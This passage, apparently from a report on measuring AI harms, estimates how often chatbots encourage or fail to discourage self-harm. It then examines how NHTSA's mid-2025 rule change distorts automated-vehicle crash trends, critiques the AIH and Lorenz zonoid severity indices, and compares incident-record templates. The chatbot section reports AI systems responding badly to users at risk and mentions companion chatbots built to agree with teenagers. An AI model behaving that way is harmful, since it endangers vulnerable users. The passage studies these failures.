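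Mengesha and colleagues estimate exposure, the opportunity for harm, alongside the harm itself, to separate how dangerous a system is from how much it is used. They begin with a precisely worded question. For chatbots and self-harm, they ask in how many conversations each year a chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them, when US users seek support about them.

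The incident databases could not answer it, because reports that stand for many cases distorted their counts. The team built an estimate from other sources:

1. It estimated the number of Americans using chatbots each week, which grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. It applied OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
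3. It used OpenAI's tests to estimate how often ChatGPT's default model responded badly, which was 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

Harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, a factor of 1.7, while the number of relevant conversations tripled, so the share of relevant conversations that were harmful fell from 60% to about 33%.

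The team simulated rough error margins for these numbers, assuming that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The simulation gave a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating" (use grew and harm per use fell), 9.8% to "escalating" (harm per use rose and use did not fall) and 31.6% to "unclassifiable". This favours the view that chatbots became safer per conversation, but not by a wide margin.

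The margins don't reflect how the estimates depend on each other. The harm figure is the exposure figure multiplied by the share of bad responses, so a mistake in the number of users mostly cancels out of the rate. The fall in the rate depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own models and on the assumption that other companies' chatbots improved at the same pace. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is a weakness. Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini, and teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known suicide cases, often use companion chatbots built to agree with them.

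"Mitigating" is also an odd word for a year in which harmful conversations increased by 1.6 million. Judging whether safety training works requires the rate, but a crisis helpline needs the total to decide how many people to hire.

Sometimes the data can't settle a question, and it is better to say so. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether AI-enabled attacks were causing more data breaches at large financial firms. Verizon's yearly survey showed breaches at such firms falling from 117 to 50, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The team thinks the fall came mostly from changes in which organisations supplied data to Verizon. No source recorded whether the attackers had used AI, and the team left the trend unclassified.

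### A reporting threshold that moved in mid-year

Data on self-driving cars is much better than data on chatbots, but a change in the reporting rules can still distort a trend. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. The requirement applies if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

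Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. Their simulation gave "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

Their account doesn't mention that NHTSA changed the rules in 2025. Under the earlier version, any injury or property damage made a crash reportable, according to the law firm Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023). NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, sets a $1,000 threshold for property damage, with exceptions. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, points out the main gap, shown in the third row below.

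| Crash involving an automated driving system | Before 16 June 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle needs towing | Report | Report within five days |
| Another car hits the automated car, causing $1,500 of damage | Report | Report the following month |
| Another car hits the automated car, causing $600 of damage | Report | No report |
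| The automated car hits a parked car, causing $600 of damage | Report | Report the following month |

Raising the reporting threshold lowers the number of reported crashes and makes the remaining ones look more severe on average. Suppose companies report 100 crashes under the old rule, of which 50 are light knocks from other cars and 10 send somebody to hospital. If the new rule excludes the light knocks, companies report 50 crashes, and the share that send somebody to hospital rises from 10% to 20%, even though the crashes are the same.

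NHTSA made other changes at the same time. According to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, generally only one company now has to report each crash, whereas several might have reported the same one before. The agency's charts also now sort crashes by the type of system engaged instead of the type installed. NHTSA keeps earlier reports in a separate archive.

NHTSA doesn't seem to have published an estimate of how many reports the new rule removed. At the 2024 rate, 187 million miles would have produced about 1,760 crashes, roughly 740 more than the 1,021 on record. The rule would have had to remove about that many reports to account for the whole improvement, which seems unlikely in six and a half months.

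The mileage is uncertain too. For 2025 the team extrapolated from announcements by Waymo, the largest operator, and averaged two figures for Waymo's share of the industry, 49% of the miles and 68% of the crash reports. If the true share was 68%, the cars drove about 137 million miles, the 2025 rate was 7.5, and about 270 missing reports would cancel the improvement, which is easier to believe. The fall in crashes per mile is probably real, but the 2025 rate of 5.4 may be too low.

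A safer comparison would use only the kinds of crash that companies had to report under both versions, such as those that caused a death, a hospital visit or an airbag deployment. Even then, an analyst has to check whether the definitions changed. Buchalter notes that the earlier rule covered pedestrians and cyclists "involved" in a crash, which could include somebody who only helped cause it, while the new one covers them only if a vehicle strikes them.

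NHTSA's defence of the change is reasonable. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning system for defects and explains that "fender bender" reports seldom help find them. The agency does not intend the data for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. But it kept the 30-second rule partly because changing it would make trends hard to compare, and changing the damage threshold raises the same difficulty.

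NHTSA also declined to collect mileage, citing the burden on companies and the purpose of the programme. The burden looks small. If each of the roughly 67 companies that the agency expects to report crashes involving automated driving systems spent two hours a month on a mileage figure, that would add about 1,600 hours a year to the 19,208 the programme already takes. A single total would still hide differences between city streets and motorways, but it would be much better than no mileage data. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes a year from these systems, roughly five times the 2025 count. Without mileage, readers of its data won't be able to tell whether such a rise reflects more cars or less safe ones.

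### Combining ordered levels into an index

The MIT tracker also has no measure of exposure comparable to miles driven, and its severity ratings are only ordinal. Researchers have still tried to use such ratings to rank which harms to tackle first.

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) propose AIH, a measure designed to work with ordered levels without assuming unjustified numerical distances between them. When they tested it on incidents from the AIAAIC repository, political and physical harms were the most concentrated. Giudici and colleagues later applied it to the MIT tracker's June 2026 export.

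AIH starts with the share of incidents at or below each severity level. It plots these cumulative shares against the rank of the level, with the lowest level ranked 1 and each rank divided by the number of levels. The score is the area under the resulting curve. On the tracker's six levels, 0 to 5, the area works out as

$$\text{AIH} = \frac{\text{average rating} + 0.5}{6}$$

AIH is the average rating on a different scale, so it treats every step between levels as equal. Vei and colleagues nearly say this when they describe AIH as a linear transformation of an older index based on average rank.

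Very different sets of incidents can get the same scores. Suppose one harm category has two incidents at level 3, and another has one at level 1 and one at level 5. Both have an average of 3 and an AIH of 0.58. If these were physical harms on the scale from MIT's expert survey, the first category might contain two accidents that killed one person each, while the second would contain a bruise and an event that killed more than a million people.

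The average also covers every incident in the collection, including those unrelated to the harm in question. If the database added a thousand deepfake scams, the AIH for physical harm would fall even though no physical injury had become milder. Vei and colleagues report that their rankings held up when they added noise to the annotations. This is reassuring about random errors, but not about raters being consistently harsher on one kind of harm.

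Giudici and colleagues then use a Lorenz zonoid, which does not assume that severity levels are equally spaced. A Lorenz curve plots the cumulative share of total income received by households, ranked from poorest to richest. The Gini index summarises how unequal the distribution is. A zonoid extends the idea to several quantities at once.

In their version, the "households" are the five severity levels from 1 to 5, and the "income" is the number of incidents at each level. There are three columns of income, for direct, indirect and inferred harm. For every possible group of levels, they calculate its share of the incidents in each column, and the zonoid is the solid shape that encloses all the resulting points. One of the indices that summarise the inequality is

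$$R_D = \frac{1}{2dn^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{d}\frac{(a_{is}-a_{js})^2}{\bar{a}_s^2}}$$

Here *a*ᵢₛ is the number of incidents at level *i* in column *s*, *ā*ₛ is the average number per level in that column, *n* is 5 and *d* is 3.

The formula compares every level with every other and doesn't use their order. The index would be 0.462 whether all the incidents in all three columns were at level 1 or all were at level 5. A high value means that the incidents are concentrated in a few levels, whichever levels those are.

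| Harm category | AIH, direct harm | Average rating this implies | Zonoid index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 1.65 | 0.359 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 1.34 | 0.391 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 1.14 | 0.438 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0.461 |

The two measures rank these categories in opposite orders. Environmental harm has the highest zonoid index because almost every incident has the lowest positive rating for it. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high index doesn't mean greater severity, but they also suggest that the categories with the highest index may deserve a closer look when setting priorities. A regulator who followed this suggestion would start with environmental harm, even though the tracker records almost none.

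An analyst can compare two categories without either assumption by checking what share of each category's incidents is at or above each level. If one category has the larger share at level 2 and above, at level 3 and above, and so on to the top, it is worse whatever numbers the levels are given. If it has the larger share at some levels and the smaller share at others, as in the example of the two accidents, the ranking depends on how much worse a 5 is than a 3, which is a value judgement. Even a larger share at every level means little if the two categories' levels aren't comparable.

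### Recording facts that others can rate again

Most of these problems are easier to fix if the database keeps the facts behind each rating. For example, an analyst can apply the $1,000 threshold to crashes from both 2024 and 2025 if the database records what each crash cost, but not if it records only whether each crash was reportable.

Two published templates contain many of the necessary fields. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a brief from Georgetown's CSET, lists seven severity factors, including how long the harm lasted, whether people can be restored to their earlier position, and whether they could opt out of the system's decision. Dixon and Frase leave the design of a rating scale to later work. The template by Sidhu and colleagues has fewer fields describing the harm, but lets reporters mark dates, numbers of people and costs as known, estimated or unknown. It also links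 a first report to later ones.

The table applies both to the hospital case, supposing that the triage tool ranked 40,000 patients in the six weeks.

| Fact | Hospital's entry | Dixon and Frase | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | 2 patients waited too long | Yes | Yes, with users and non-users separate |
| Deaths and injuries | No deaths, 1 lasting injury | No separate count | No separate count |
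| Cost | $800,000 to $1.2 million | No set field for the amount | Yes |
| Duration | Fault: six weeks. Injury: permanent | How long the harm lasted | When the fault began and ended |
| Reversibility | The injury is irreversible | Yes | No |
| Confidence | Injury known, cost estimated | No | Yes |
| Exposure | 40,000 patients ranked | No | No |

The templates complement each other well, but even together they lack a count of deaths and injuries, which the strictest thresholds depend on. They also lack a field for the number of people who could have been affected. Dixon and Frase define "exposed population size" as the number of people the incident adversely affected, which for the hospital is two at most, out of 40,000 patients who could have been.

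An outsider can use the completed record to rate the case under the MIT survey's scale, the AI Act or the OECD's definitions. If doctors later find that the patient has recovered, the outsider can change one entry and redo each rating. A database that stored only "physical harm: 2" would not show that anything needed changing, since a temporary but severe injury is also a 2.

Sidhu and colleagues note that reporters may not know on the first day how many people an incident harmed or whether the damage is reversible. Those fields could be optional at first and compulsory in the final report. Entering "unknown" is still useful because it keeps later readers from treating a blank as zero.

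### Converting one scheme into another

When the facts are missing, people try to convert the labels directly. Such conversions often work in one direction only.

| Starting label | Converted to | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss (Dixon and Frase) | OECD | Hazard or serious hazard |
| Hazard (OECD) | Dixon and Frase | Near miss or hazard |
| Physical harm 3 (MIT survey) | OECD | Serious incident or disaster |
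| Serious incident (OECD) | MIT survey, physical harm | Any level |
| Physical harm 2 (MIT survey) | OECD | Incident or serious incident |
| Moderate (CSET 2021) | OECD | Hazard or incident, serious or not |

The first two rows lose information because the OECD uses "hazard" for what Dixon and Frase separate into near misses and hazards. For them, a near miss is an event, such as a self-driving car running a stop sign when no other car is there, while a hazard is an unsafe condition that has not yet led to an event. They would make reporting mandatory for near misses and voluntary for hazards. If a country stored both as OECD hazards and then adopted their proposal, it could not tell from the labels which records companies would have had to file.

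An incident that the OECD classes as serious can fall at any MIT level for physical harm, because it may not involve injuries. A serious breach of rights that physically hurt nobody would be a 1. CSET's "moderate" is hard to convert because it includes near misses.

Converting ratings between schemes is most reliable where both draw a line in the same place. A single death makes an event at least a serious incident for the OECD, meets the first outcome in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, and separates level 2 from level 3 on the MIT survey's scale. Fatal incidents would therefore be roughly comparable across these schemes, provided that the schemes also agreed on what counts as one incident and on whether AI caused the death.

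When a rating on one scale doesn't correspond to a single category on another, converting between them can only give a range. If a database holds 100 incidents with a physical harm rating of 2 and no other rating above 1, anywhere from 0 to 100 of them could be OECD serious incidents. Finding the exact number would require checking the reports for lasting injuries.
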